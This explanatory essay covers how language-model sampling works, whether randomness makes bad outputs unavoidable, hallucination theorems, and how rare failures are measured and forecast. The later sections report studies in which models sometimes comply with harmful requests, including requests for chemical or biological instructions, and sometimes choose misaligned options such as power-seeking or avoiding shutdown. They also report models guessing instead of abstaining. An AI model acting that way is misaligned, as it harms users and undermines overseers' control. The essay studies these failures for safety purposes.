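# Can AI systems that choose their outputs at random avoid bad thoughts and outputs, and would deterministic designs solve the problem?

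## The question, and how a language model picks its words

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token at a time. A token is a whole word, part of a word, or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In most products, a separate routine then picks one by a weighted random draw, called sampling. Sampling is the main reason two people who type the same question into the same chatbot can get different answers. A system whose output can differ between runs on the same input is called non-deterministic.

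The variation usually changes only the wording and does no harm. But a random draw that can land on many tokens may also land on a bad one, such as the start of an insult, a wrong dose, or a command that deletes a file. This raises the question of whether a system that picks its words at random can avoid bad outputs, or bad steps on the way to an output, and whether removing the randomness would solve the problem.

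### The argument in four premises

On 15 December 2024, a user with the pen name Roko raised a version of this question on LessWrong, a web forum where people discuss the risks of advanced AI. Roko (2024), in *Is AI alignment a purely functional property?*, asked whether people there judge an AI system only by its inputs and outputs, or also by what happens in between. ("Alignment" means, roughly, that a system does what its designers and users intend.) On the functional view, a wicked thought doesn't matter if a later component cancels it, because only the mapping from inputs to outputs counts. Participants disagreed about whether the thought would still matter.

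One commenter sidestepped the choice. If there is any non-determinism at all, the commenter wrote, then the potential for bad thoughts is unavoidable, and whatever one calls "the AI" has to deal with them as part of its function. Either that, or there is a deterministic solution. The whole comment is one tentative sentence with a question mark at the end, but it contains a real argument, which can be set out in four premises:

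1. The system picks its outputs by sampling.
2. Sampling leaves every undesired thought and every undesired output possible.
3. Therefore the system itself must handle undesired thoughts and outputs.
4. Alternatively, removing the randomness would be enough.

An undesired output is text the system releases or an action it takes that its designers or users would reject. An undesired thought is a step inside the system, such as a line of written reasoning or a plan under consideration, that they would reject if the system acted on it.

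"Function" here means the input-output mapping of the whole system, not its purpose. If the system samples its outputs, this mapping takes each question to a range of possible answers, each with a probability. The whole system includes everything between the user's question and the reply: the model, the routine that draws the tokens, any filter that inspects the draft, and any program code that carries out actions. Suppose a model drafts an abusive reply once in a thousand runs, and a filter catches every one. Abusive replies are then part of the model's mapping but not the system's. On this reading, the demand that the system handle bad thoughts is milder than it sounds, because it leaves open which component handles them and at what stage.

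The argument's first two premises are claims about machinery, and the machinery is simple enough to follow step by step.

### From scores to a word

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, traces a single step of generation. The context is all the text the model has at that step, including the instructions, the user's question, and whatever the model has already written. The model turns the context into a list of numbers, h. Training has fixed a second list, w_i, for each token i in the vocabulary. To score a token, the model multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and adds a constant specific to that token. The result is the score z_i, also known as a logit. A token whose list lines up well with h gets a high score.

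In the tutorial's toy case, a customer has written in about a refund, and h is (1.0, 0.5). The token for looking up the order has the list (2.0, 1.0) and a constant of zero, so its score is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. Real models do the same calculation with far longer lists and tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens.

Scores can be negative and do not add up to one, so they cannot serve as probabilities. A formula by the name of softmax converts them:

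p_i = exp(z_i / T) / sum over all tokens j of exp(z_j / T)

Here exp is the exponential function, which turns any number into a positive one. Dividing by the sum makes the results add up to one. T is the temperature, which the operator sets.

Suppose a vocabulary has only three tokens, with scores 2, 1 and −3, and the third begins something nobody wants. At T = 1, the exponentials are about 7.389, 2.718 and 0.050, which sum to 10.157, so the probabilities are 72.7%, 26.8% and 0.5%. At T = 0.5, the scores double to 4, 2 and −6 before the exponential, which widens the gaps between the tokens. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution instead.

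| Setting | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 59.2% | 35.9% | 4.9% |
| T = 1 | 72.7% | 26.8% | 0.5% |
| T = 0.5 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 0.004% |
| Greedy decoding | always | never | never |

Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 made the unwanted token about 120 times rarer, but still possible. Its probability is exp(−5/T) times the favourite's, which is positive at every temperature T above zero. Softmax never assigns a token a probability of exactly zero, which is the mathematical basis for the claim that sampling leaves everything possible.

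Lowering the temperature shifts probability toward the highest-scoring tokens, whether or not they are wanted. It helped in this case because the unwanted token had the lowest score. If the unwanted token had been the one with score 2, the same change would have raised its probability from 72.7% to 88.1%.

The program then lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, generates a number in that range, and picks the token whose stretch of the line contains that number. At T = 1, the first token covers 0 to 0.727, the second covers 0.727 to 0.995, and the third covers the rest, so a draw of 0.40 gives the first token, 0.80 the second, and 0.997 the third. At T = 0.5, the boundaries move to 0.881 and 0.99996, so 0.80 now gives the first token and 0.997 the second.

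Many systems trim the list of tokens before drawing. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, sets the rest to zero and rescales. Top-p sampling keeps the shortest list of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total p. With k = 2 or p = 0.9, the third token in the example drops out, and the other two have probabilities of 73.1% and 26.9%. Every token stays possible under plain sampling, but once an operator turns on one of these cutoffs, some tokens become impossible, at least for that step. Both cutoffs remove tokens by probability rank, regardless of whether they are good or bad, so a harmful token can still be drawn if it is among the most probable.

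After the draw, the program appends the chosen token to the context and the model scores the whole vocabulary again. This repeats until the text is complete. Because each choice becomes part of the input to the next, a single different token early on shifts every later probability, and two runs that share their first fifty tokens can produce quite different texts. Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10^93 possible twenty-token continuations for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, far too many for anyone to go through and remove the bad ones by hand.

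### Taking the draw away, or fixing it

The simplest way to remove the randomness is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. In the example, it returns the first token on every run. Programmers often call this temperature 0. The formula would divide by zero at that setting, so software that accepts a temperature of 0 treats it as a special case and usually picks the token with the highest score. If two tokens tie, the software follows a fixed rule, typically taking the one that comes first in the list.

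A less obvious way is to keep the draw and fix its outcome. The "random" numbers in a computer come from a pseudo-random number generator, an ordinary algorithm whose outputs look haphazard but follow entirely from its starting number, the seed. Two runs with the same seed, context and probabilities pick the same token at each step, so their texts match to the end. Hydari and Iqbal supply a script to demonstrate this. It loads two separate copies of GPT-2, a small, old language model, gives both the same seed, and has each sample from its top 50 candidates at a temperature of 0.8. On an ordinary processor with matching software, the two copies should write identical text.

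Sampling is therefore not the same as being non-deterministic. A model with a fixed seed still samples, because it picks every token by a weighted draw, but the same input gives the same output each time. This is a problem for the commenter's argument, because fixing the seed makes a system deterministic without changing the probabilities. If the draw for a particular question happens to be 0.997, the system in the example will produce the unwanted token every time anyone asks that question. Fixing the seed thus replaces a small chance of the unwanted token on every run with certainty on a few inputs. Anyone who argues that determinism would be enough has to specify which kind they mean, and greedy decoding is the more promising candidate.

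Even greedy decoding gives identical results only under controlled conditions. In a commercial service, small numerical differences between runs can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. Results can also vary for reasons outside the model. When an assistant looks something up, a web page may have changed, a database may have a new row, or a tool may time out, and fixing the random seed prevents none of these. Users can therefore get different answers to the same question from a system that never picks a token at random.

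### Reasoning, answers and actions

So far every token has counted as output. In practice a system produces several kinds of text, and the difference affects what "thought" means in the argument.

Many recent models write out reasoning before they answer, and the user may see all of it, a summary, or nothing. The model produces this reasoning by the same loop of scoring, drawing and appending that it uses for the answer, so sampling can put an undesired line into either one. A line in the reasoning stays in the context and changes the probabilities of what follows. The model may then reject the idea or build on it.

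Hydari and Iqbal stress that, given the same context and controlled numerical conditions, a standard model's network performs the same multiplications in the same order and produces the same scores. The network does not search at random; chance enters afterwards, when the model draws a word using those scores. This narrows the commenter's claim about thoughts. Randomness can explain why a bad thought appears in the written reasoning on one run and not on another. But anything objectionable in the network's internal computation for a given context is not due to chance, and it will recur whenever that context does.

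The final answer is the text that the user receives, while an action is text that another program carries out. To use a tool, the model writes a request in an agreed format, and ordinary software parses it and then, for example, searches the database, sends the email or issues the refund. The tutorial continues the refund example with four options, whose scores at T = 1 give probabilities of 63.7% for looking up the order, 20.2% for passing the case to a human, 14.2% for asking the customer to clarify, and 1.9% for denying the request. The chance of an immediate denial falls to about 0.1% at T = 0.5 and rises to 7.9% at T = 2. In a real system the name of an action spans several tokens, so two runs diverge at the first token that differs. The program's result goes back into the context, and the agent's next step starts from a changed situation.

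A small difference in generated text can have a large effect when an agent acts on it. For example, a data-analysis agent may write a database query that selects customers whose status is "active", or one that also includes those whose status is "pending". Someone skimming the two queries would hardly notice the difference, but the resulting reports would cover different sets of customers. A stray token in a chat often produces only an odd phrase, but in an agent it may change the steps that follow. Hydari and Iqbal therefore advise operators to check actions and their arguments before execution, in addition to inspecting the generated text.

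The number of steps between drawing a bad token and any resulting harm varies from case to case. A bad line of reasoning may be followed by many more tokens, a filter and a person who has to approve the action before it leads to an undesired output. But a bad token in a tool request may take effect after passing through only a parser.

### Deterministic, predictable, reliable, safe

The proposal that removing the randomness would be enough draws much of its appeal from running together four properties that come apart easily.

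A system is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output, and predictable if someone can tell what it will do without running it. A deterministic system can be unpredictable. A pseudo-random generator, for example, is fully deterministic but designed to produce numbers that nobody would guess. Similarly, the only practical way to learn how a language model under greedy decoding will answer a new question is usually to run it. A system can also be predictable without being deterministic. A casino can't tell where the roulette ball will land on the next spin, but it can estimate very accurately what the wheel will earn over a year.

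A reliable system does what it is supposed to do nearly always, over the range of inputs it meets. A system that draws its outputs at random can be reliable if all the answers with any real probability are acceptable, since it then hardly matters which one it draws. A deterministic system can still be unreliable. Suppose the token with score 2 in the example begins a wrong answer and the token with score 1 begins the right one. Sampling at T = 1 gets it right 27% of the time, and greedy decoding never does. Greedy decoding's error here is a systematic failure, meaning one that is built into a design and recurs whenever its trigger recurs.

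Safety concerns harm, so an unreliable chatbot can still be safe. One that answers half of all questions with "I don't know" is safe for most purposes. A chatbot that gives correct and complete instructions for any request is reliable, but this makes it dangerous when someone requests instructions for causing harm.

A clock that is always an hour slow is deterministic, but it is always wrong. An owner who notices the error can correct for it, which would be impossible if the clock wandered at random, but the regularity doesn't help an owner who hasn't noticed. Repeatable runs help engineers find and correct errors in the same way. Hydari and Iqbal recommend greedy or seeded runs for testing a system before release and for reconstructing what went wrong after an incident, but they add that this is no reason to conclude that a system in use should always run that way.

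## What "unavoidable" can mean

The LessWrong commenter called the potential for bad thoughts unavoidable in any system with some non-determinism. "Unavoidable" could mean three things, which differ greatly in strength. It could mean only that a bad output has a probability above zero, which tells us almost nothing about how likely it is. It could mean that a bad output will probably turn up somewhere because so many people use the system. Or it could mean that someone who wants the bad output can find a prompt that produces it.

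Whether a bad output is possible, and how often one would occur at scale, are questions of arithmetic. Whether a system resists deliberate attempts to prompt bad outputs depends on what attackers can find, so it requires separate evidence.

### Every finite string is possible

Softmax gives every token a positive probability at every step, provided that the scores are finite and T is above zero. Now take any string of tokens t_1, t_2, …, t_m. The model writes exactly this string if it draws t_1, then t_2 given t_1, and so on, and finally draws the special token that ends the text:

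P(t_1 … t_m) = p(t_1) × p(t_2 | t_1) × … × p(t_m | t_1 … t_{m−1}) × p(end | t_1 … t_m)

Each token's probability is positive, and so is the product of finitely many such probabilities. A model under plain sampling can therefore write any finite string built from its vocabulary, after any prompt, within the operator's length limit. The model generates its written reasoning the same way, so the proof also covers undesired thoughts in that reasoning.

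Designers want a model to give every string a probability above zero, because training scores the model by the logarithm of the probability it gives to real text. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single sentence in that text with a probability of zero would make the whole score minus infinity. Older language models counted how often short word sequences occurred in a sample of text. According to *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, such counts leave almost every possible string with a probability of zero.

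However, the proof guarantees only a tiny minimum probability. If the highest and lowest scores differ by G and the vocabulary has V tokens, then no token's probability at temperature T falls below exp(−G/T)/V. With G = 30, T = 1 and 50,000 tokens, that lower bound is about 2 × 10^−18. For twenty such tokens in a row it is about 10^−355, which is positive but too small to matter in practice.

### Where the proof stops applying

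A token that scores 30 below the favourite has about 10^−13 times the favourite's probability at T = 1, and about 10^−26 times at T = 0.5. Computers also store these numbers with limited precision. In single precision, the common 32-bit format, the smallest positive number is about 1.4 × 10^−45, so the exponential rounds to zero once the score gap divided by T exceeds about 103. In the coarser 16-bit format, the limit is about 17. The random draw can be coarse as well. If a generator returns one of 2^24 (about 17 million) evenly spaced numbers, a token whose stretch of the line is much shorter than the spacing usually falls between two of them, and no draw will pick it.

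The cutoffs of top-k and top-p sampling matter much more. Any string that needs an excluded token at any point falls outside the support, the set of outputs with nonzero probability. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and k is 50, only one in 10^60 of the possible twenty-token continuations can be produced. The premise that sampling leaves every output possible is therefore literally false for any system that uses such a cutoff.

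*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues, 2024) proves that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero probability of occurring at that point in the text the model imitates. The paper adds that any such threshold also discards some tokens that could occur. But people do write insults and threats, so this guarantee does not exclude them.

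Rescaling the remaining tokens can make an unwanted token more likely. A token with a 10% share rises to 11.1% if it survives a cutoff that keeps 90% of the probability. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* that the rescaling factor changes from step to step, which can make less desirable strings come up more often. If the cutoff excludes the end token at every step, the text never ends.

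### Cutting tokens does not cut meanings

A dangerous instruction does the same damage if it is reworded, misspelled, or translated into Portuguese, so preventing one exact string is not enough. Similarly, Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, analyse pieces of information instead of tokens because a language has exponentially many ways to describe one fact.

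Suppose a harmful message takes twenty tokens, and each token has one alternative that leaves the meaning unchanged. The message then has 2^20 possible wordings, or about a million. If each wording has a probability of one in a trillion, the message has a probability of about one in a million. The probability of failure is the sum of the probabilities of all undesired strings, so it can be appreciable even if each string is very unlikely.

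A cutoff makes the message impossible to generate only if it excludes at least one token from every wording. A cutoff based on probability doesn't tend to do that, because it drops wordings with unusual words and keeps those with common ones. Once the model has written half of a harmful sentence, the words that complete it are often the most probable ones available.

The cutoff sometimes excludes a meaning altogether. If the model gives one token a 95% probability and p is 0.9, only that token remains. If the same happens at every step of a short factual answer, the model can produce only that answer. But this is most likely on prompts where the risk was already smallest because the model was nearly certain.

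### From possible to likely

Let p be the failure probability, the chance that one run ends in an undesired output. A single run goes well with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, n of them all go well with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For small p this is very close to 1 − exp(−pn), so it depends almost entirely on pn, the expected number of failures. When pn is far below 1, the chance of at least one failure is about pn. When pn equals 1, it is about 63%.

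| Failure probability per run | A million runs | A billion runs (one day) | 365 billion runs (one year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−6 | 63% | practically certain | practically certain |
| 10^−9 | 0.1% | 63% | practically certain |
| 10^−12 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 31% |
| 10^−15 | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 0.04% |

The last two columns represent a service that handles a billion requests a day. A failure probability p of one in a million, too low for testing by hand to detect, would give such a service about a thousand failures every day. To keep the chance of even one failure in a year below 1%, the operator would need p below about 2.7 × 10^−14, or one in 36 trillion. At this scale, a possible failure becomes likely for a wide range of small values of p, but not for all of them. Where real systems fall in the table has to be measured.

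The formula assumes that the runs are independent, and they often are not. Thousands of users may copy the same prompt, or thousands of requests may draw on the same altered web page. In the extreme case, a million runs repeat the same question with the same seed and all produce the same output. If p is one in a million, the chance of any failure is then one in a million instead of 63%, but if one run fails, all million do. The expected number of failures is one either way. Dependence makes it less likely that any run fails but causes more failures at once when one does, which is worse for some harms.

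The formula also uses a single p, although some prompts are far riskier than others. It still holds with the average p if prompts arrive independently from a stable mix. But a system that fails once in a million runs on every prompt has the same average p as one that always fails on one prompt in a million and never on the rest. The table gives the same figures for both, although an engineer could fix the second by finding the prompt.

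### The same dispute about false statements

Researchers call a plausible falsehood from a language model a hallucination, and they have argued for several years about whether hallucination is inevitable. Much of the disagreement comes from using "inevitable" to mean different things.

In the weakest sense, hallucination is unavoidable if its probability is always above zero, which plain softmax sampling guarantees. Kalai and Vempala remark that a model which gives every string a positive probability must hallucinate with positive probability, and add that hallucinations will be rare if that probability is small. *Innovation* (2026), which works in their framework, defines a model as hallucinating if it puts any probability at all on statements outside the source of its training text. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it can produce a statement that Wikipedia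 lacks, and every model under plain softmax sampling can, however rarely.

Kalai and Vempala's main theorem is far stronger, because it puts a floor under the rate. It concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. With a probability of at least 99% over the choice of training set,

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

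Here n is the number of training documents, and M is the share of them whose fact appears in no other document. A model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability appear, on average, with the same probability in real text, just as it rains on about 30% of the days when a good forecaster predicts a 30% chance of rain.

M is the right quantity because the share of items seen exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. A calibrated model therefore leaves about that much probability for facts it has not seen. Because it cannot distinguish unseen truths from the far more numerous falsehoods, nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. If there are a million documents, half of which contain a fact found nowhere else, and the model is perfectly calibrated with a million falsehoods for every fact, the bound is 0.5 − 0.0003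 − 0.007, or about 49%.

The bound makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the documents are independent and free of errors, that each contains at most one fact, that no unseen fact is much likelier than the others, and that the model writes without a prompt. It gives no reason to expect errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or in the titles of published papers, which usually appear many times. Kalai and Vempala prove that frequent errors are inevitable for calibrated models on one kind of fact. They warn against reading this as a proof that hallucination is inevitable, since further training can lower the rate while making calibration worse.

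In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extend the bound to prompts and to models that can answer "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, their theorem implies that a calibrated model trained on ten billion examples has an error rate of at least 19.3% on birthday questions. They argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had only their initial training on a large body of text. Their counterexample is a program that answers from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated, as any model that makes no errors must be under their theorem, and it cannot answer most of what people ask.

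Models can abstain, but they often guess instead, and Kalai and colleagues blame the tests. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right raises the expected score. They propose that test instructions state a penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one earns one, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure.

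Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, prove a different kind of result. They treat a model as a program that returns one string for each input, and compare it with a function f that gives the single correct answer. The models can be listed as h_0, h_1, h_2, ... and the inputs as s_0, s_1, s_2, .... If f(s_i) is chosen to differ from h_i's answer to s_i for every i, then every model on the list is wrong at least once. If f(s_i) is instead chosen to differ from the answers that all the models from h_0 to h_i give to s_i, then each model h_k is wrong on every input from s_k onwards, which is infinitely many.

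The proof defines the correct answers specifically to contradict the models. It therefore shows that no model can be right about every task someone could define, but not that a given model errs on any of the tasks users would set. Xu and colleagues also name some concrete tasks that models with limited running time cannot do, such as listing all 2^n strings of length n in a two-letter alphabet. They accept that a model which never answers never hallucinates, and that the theorem does not cover models with access to a database or a calculator. The argument does not involve sampling and applies equally to greedy decoding, so it does not support the idea that randomness is the source of hallucinations.

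In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) combine the two kinds of claim. They first strengthen Xu and colleagues' result by showing that there is a single standard of correctness by which every deterministic model errs on infinitely many inputs. They then prove that one training procedure can make the probability of an error as small as desired for any standard of correctness and any mix of inputs. The training data must be correct, drawn from the same mix of inputs, and plentiful enough. Working out in advance how much data is enough also requires some knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be.

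The two results are compatible because an infinite set can have a tiny probability. For example, suppose the number 1 has a probability of 1/2, the number 2 has a probability of 1/4, and so on, halving each time. Infinitely many numbers are greater than 20, but together they have a probability of about one in a million. The models are deterministic, so each one either always errs on a given input or never does, and the probability concerns which input arrives.

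The training procedure in the proof memorises every question and answer it sees and returns an empty string for anything else. The data it needs grows exponentially with the length of the inputs. For an alphabet of 27 symbols and inputs of up to 20 characters, it needs more than 10^30 examples. Suzuki and colleagues do not suggest that anyone should build this. They argue that when hallucination is a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not the theorem about infinitely many inputs. That seems right, but whether an error rate is negligible still depends on n. With a billion daily requests, an error rate of one in a million produces a thousand errors a day.

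### Treating the rate as the problem

In *A non-anthropomorphized view of LLMs* (2025), a post on the blog ADD / XOR / ROL, the pseudonymous blogger halvar.flake extends this emphasis on rates from falsehoods to all undesirable outputs. The post describes a language model as a function that generates sequences of words, and treats alignment as the task of quantifying and bounding the probability of undesirable sequences. Ideally, one could guarantee that a given model produces an undesirable sequence once in every N runs. In the blogger's view, talking about a model's values or goals muddles the matter. Goedecke, in *Why we should anthropomorphize LLMs*, accepts the description of models as mappings between sequences but defends describing them in human terms.

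The proposal has a clear advantage over the word "unavoidable" because a bound on p can be compared with the number of runs. But the post acknowledges that, for any undesirable output that is short enough, someone can search for the context that makes it most probable, and an average over ordinary use will not show how probable the output is in that context.

Calculating the bound is harder still. The probability of any single sequence is easy to compute, since it is the product of the token probabilities. The hard part is adding up the probabilities of all the undesirable sequences. People can give examples of what they reject, but they have no exact description that a program could use to identify every such sequence, and even with one there would be far too many sequences to go through. For now, anyone who wants to know p for a real system has to estimate it from samples of its output.

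## How often rare bad outputs occur, and how well this can be measured

### What a clean test can show

Suppose a tester runs a system n times, on the same mix of inputs that users will send, and sees no failure. The failure probability p may still be above zero. The chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n, so the tester can ask how large p could be before a clean test became a surprise. If a surprise means a chance of 5% or less, the limit is the p that solves

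(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If a system fails with probability p on each independent run, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is close to exp(−pn) for small p. Since exp(−3) is about 0.05, the 95% upper limit on p after n clean runs is about 3/n. After 1,000 clean runs, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the system fails in fewer than about 3 runs per 1,000. This means that if the true rate were higher, the test would have found at least one failure at least 95% of the time.

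Supporting the claim that p is below one in a million takes three million runs without a failure. The service with a billion requests a day needs p below about 2.7 × 10^−14 to have a 99% chance of a year without failures. Supporting that claim would take about 10^14 runs without a failure, which is some 300 years of the service's traffic.

The rule also assumes that the tester recognises every failure. If a judge, human or automatic, spots only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. A judge can also flag good outputs by mistake. If it does this for one good output in a thousand, a million runs will produce about 1,000 false alarms, but only about one real failure if the true rate is one in a million.

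Aerospace engineers have also faced this problem. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines software for uses such as flight control, where a typical requirement is a failure probability of at most 10^−9 over a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 1.14 million years of operation. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the expected wait for the first failure to 114 years, and one failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate.

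The software they had in mind was deterministic. Such a program is always right or always wrong on a given input, and its failures look random only because its inputs arrive in an unpredictable order. The formula for the chance of at least one failure is the same as for a system that samples its outputs. Making a language model deterministic would therefore not make it easier to show by testing that its failure rate is very low.

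Butler and Finelli also looked at two shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as engineers find it, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the line to predict later rates. In one program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. On that trend, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but testers would need about 340,000 years just to find the 23rd bug.

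The other shortcut is to build a system from several parts and multiply their failure rates. Suppose three separately written programs each fail once in 10,000 hours and the system takes a majority vote. If they fail independently, two of them fail together about three times in 100 million hours. But if joint failures happen once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing will probably show none, and the engineers will claim a rate about 300 times too low. Multiplying a model's failure rate by the share of failures that a filter misses also assumes independence.

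The argument is strongest for systems that handle many inputs an hour and that engineers can't test much faster than real time. For a system that takes one input a month and can be tested in a tenth of a second per input, Butler and Finelli calculate an expected test time of 16 days. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise holds that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be scientifically justified. Language models are fairly easy to test because a developer can run thousands of copies side by side. A large developer could probably support a claimed failure rate of one in a million this way, but not one in a trillion.

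### Refusals that change from run to run

Many safety tests give a model each harmful request once and record whether it refuses. To find out how reliable a single answer is, Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful requests from two standard collections on four openly available models, 20 times each per model, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds. The models were small by current standards, with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

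Larsen counted a prompt as flipping if its label changed between runs. Averaged over the four models, 7.8% of prompts flipped across the five seeds at temperature 0, and 19.4% at temperature 1.0. Across all 20 runs, 24.9% flipped at least once. Many of these flips were between refusal and partial help, and the figure falls to 11.4% if partial help counts as refusal. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, perhaps because they are less clearly harmful.

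The models did not comply more often as randomness increased, and they complied least often at temperature 1.0, in 3.0% of responses. Larsen warns that the text may only have become less coherent at that setting, rather than safer. In this experiment, temperature clearly affected how much the verdicts varied but had no clear effect on how bad they were on average.

The flips at temperature 0 happen even though greedy decoding makes no random draw. One cause is that computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. In single precision, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 afterwards gives 0, whereas subtracting first and adding 1 afterwards gives 1. A graphics processor handles many requests together and may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next. The resulting differences in the scores are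 tiny but can reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens, and the rest of the text then continues from a different token. Larsen found that Llama 3.1 8B gave exactly the same text under all five seeds for 73.4% of prompts, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%.

The other cause was the judge, which ran at its default temperature of 1.0 and so could label the same text differently from one run to the next. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to each of 154 prompts, but the judge labeled the responses to nine of them inconsistently. At least nine of that model's 81 flips at temperature 0 therefore came from the judge, so the 7.8% average partly reflects the judge's inconsistency.

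Larsen also found that a single sample from Llama 3.1 8B, the only model in this analysis, agreed with the majority label over all 20 runs 92.5% of the time. Using three samples raised this to 95.1%. When the temperature was fixed and one sample was compared with the majority of five seeds, they agreed 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at 1.0. Greedy runs therefore mostly agree with one another, but this doesn't show that they predict what users will see from a product that samples at a higher temperature.

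Running each prompt 20 times can reveal only fairly common failures. If a model refuses a prompt in all 20 runs, it could still give a harmful answer up to 14% of the time, by the same reasoning as the 3/n rule.

### Forecasting the worst query

A model can refuse two prompts 20 times each even if the chance of a harmful answer is 5% for one and one in a billion for the other. Recording only the refusals hides this difference. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such differences in probability to predict failures too rare to appear in a small test. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

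The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the behaviour in question. A tester can calculate this for one exact string by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, even if the string is far too unlikely ever to turn up in sampling. For a broader behaviour, the tester has to sample many answers to the same query and count how many show it.

A few queries often account for most of the risk. Suppose a model receives 100,000 queries. One has a 20% chance of producing a bad output (its elicitation probability), and each of the others has a one-in-a-billion chance. Together, the others add about 0.01% to the chance of a bad output. As a model receives more queries, the highest elicitation probability among them is likely to rise, even if neither the model nor its users change. The task is then to predict this maximum from a test with far fewer queries.

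Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. They then rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. It finds that, under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. They assume the shape called Gumbel, for which

ln(share of queries that score above s) = a × s + b

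once s is high enough. They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test, set the share to 1/n, solve for s, and convert the score back into a probability. If Q(n) is the level that one query in n exceeds, the result is a power law:

ln(1/Q(n)) = C × n^(−k)

where the fitted line determines C and k. For example, suppose that Q(100) is 10^−6 and Q(1,000) is 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the law predicts that it will shrink by another third with every further tenfold increase in queries. That gives about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries, 1.7% for the worst of 100,000, and 6.5% for the worst of a million. Nobody would see a single failure in a test of 1,000 queries like these, but at a million queries the worst one would fail about once in every 15 attempts.

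To check the method, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, all trying to get instructions for making it. They then measured how likely several Claude models were to give a particular harmful answer. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the risk at 10,000 to 90,000 queries and compared the forecasts with the actual values. Their baseline fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, so ordinary queries influenced it more than extreme ones.

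| Quantity forecast | What it measures | Average error, top-ten fit | Average error, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | Highest elicitation probability among n queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | Share of queries whose probability exceeds a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | Chance of at least one bad output if each query runs once | 1.3 | 2.5 |

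The errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast results for 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all test sizes, 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. The average error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been far off.

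The direction of the errors matters too, because an underestimate makes a model look safer than it is. The top-ten fit underestimated the risk in 34% of cases and the baseline in 72%. An unbiased method would underestimate it half the time, so the top-ten fit tends to overestimate the risk.

Jones and colleagues also found that the aggregate risk can be high even when no single query is likely to produce a harmful answer. An adversary who sends enough queries can then expect to get one eventually.

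Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed answer, although a harmful answer can take many forms. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 or more answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a telltale word. The forecasts of worst-query risk were off by 0.17 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would fail more than half the time.

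In another experiment, which did not involve attackers, the researchers generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that businesses give a model to fit it to a job. They then asked the model questions with two options, one of which was misaligned, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. When the misaligned option has a probability above 50%, greedy decoding picks it every time. Using more distinct prompts therefore raises the chance that a deterministic system will fail on at least one of them, as it does for a system that samples.

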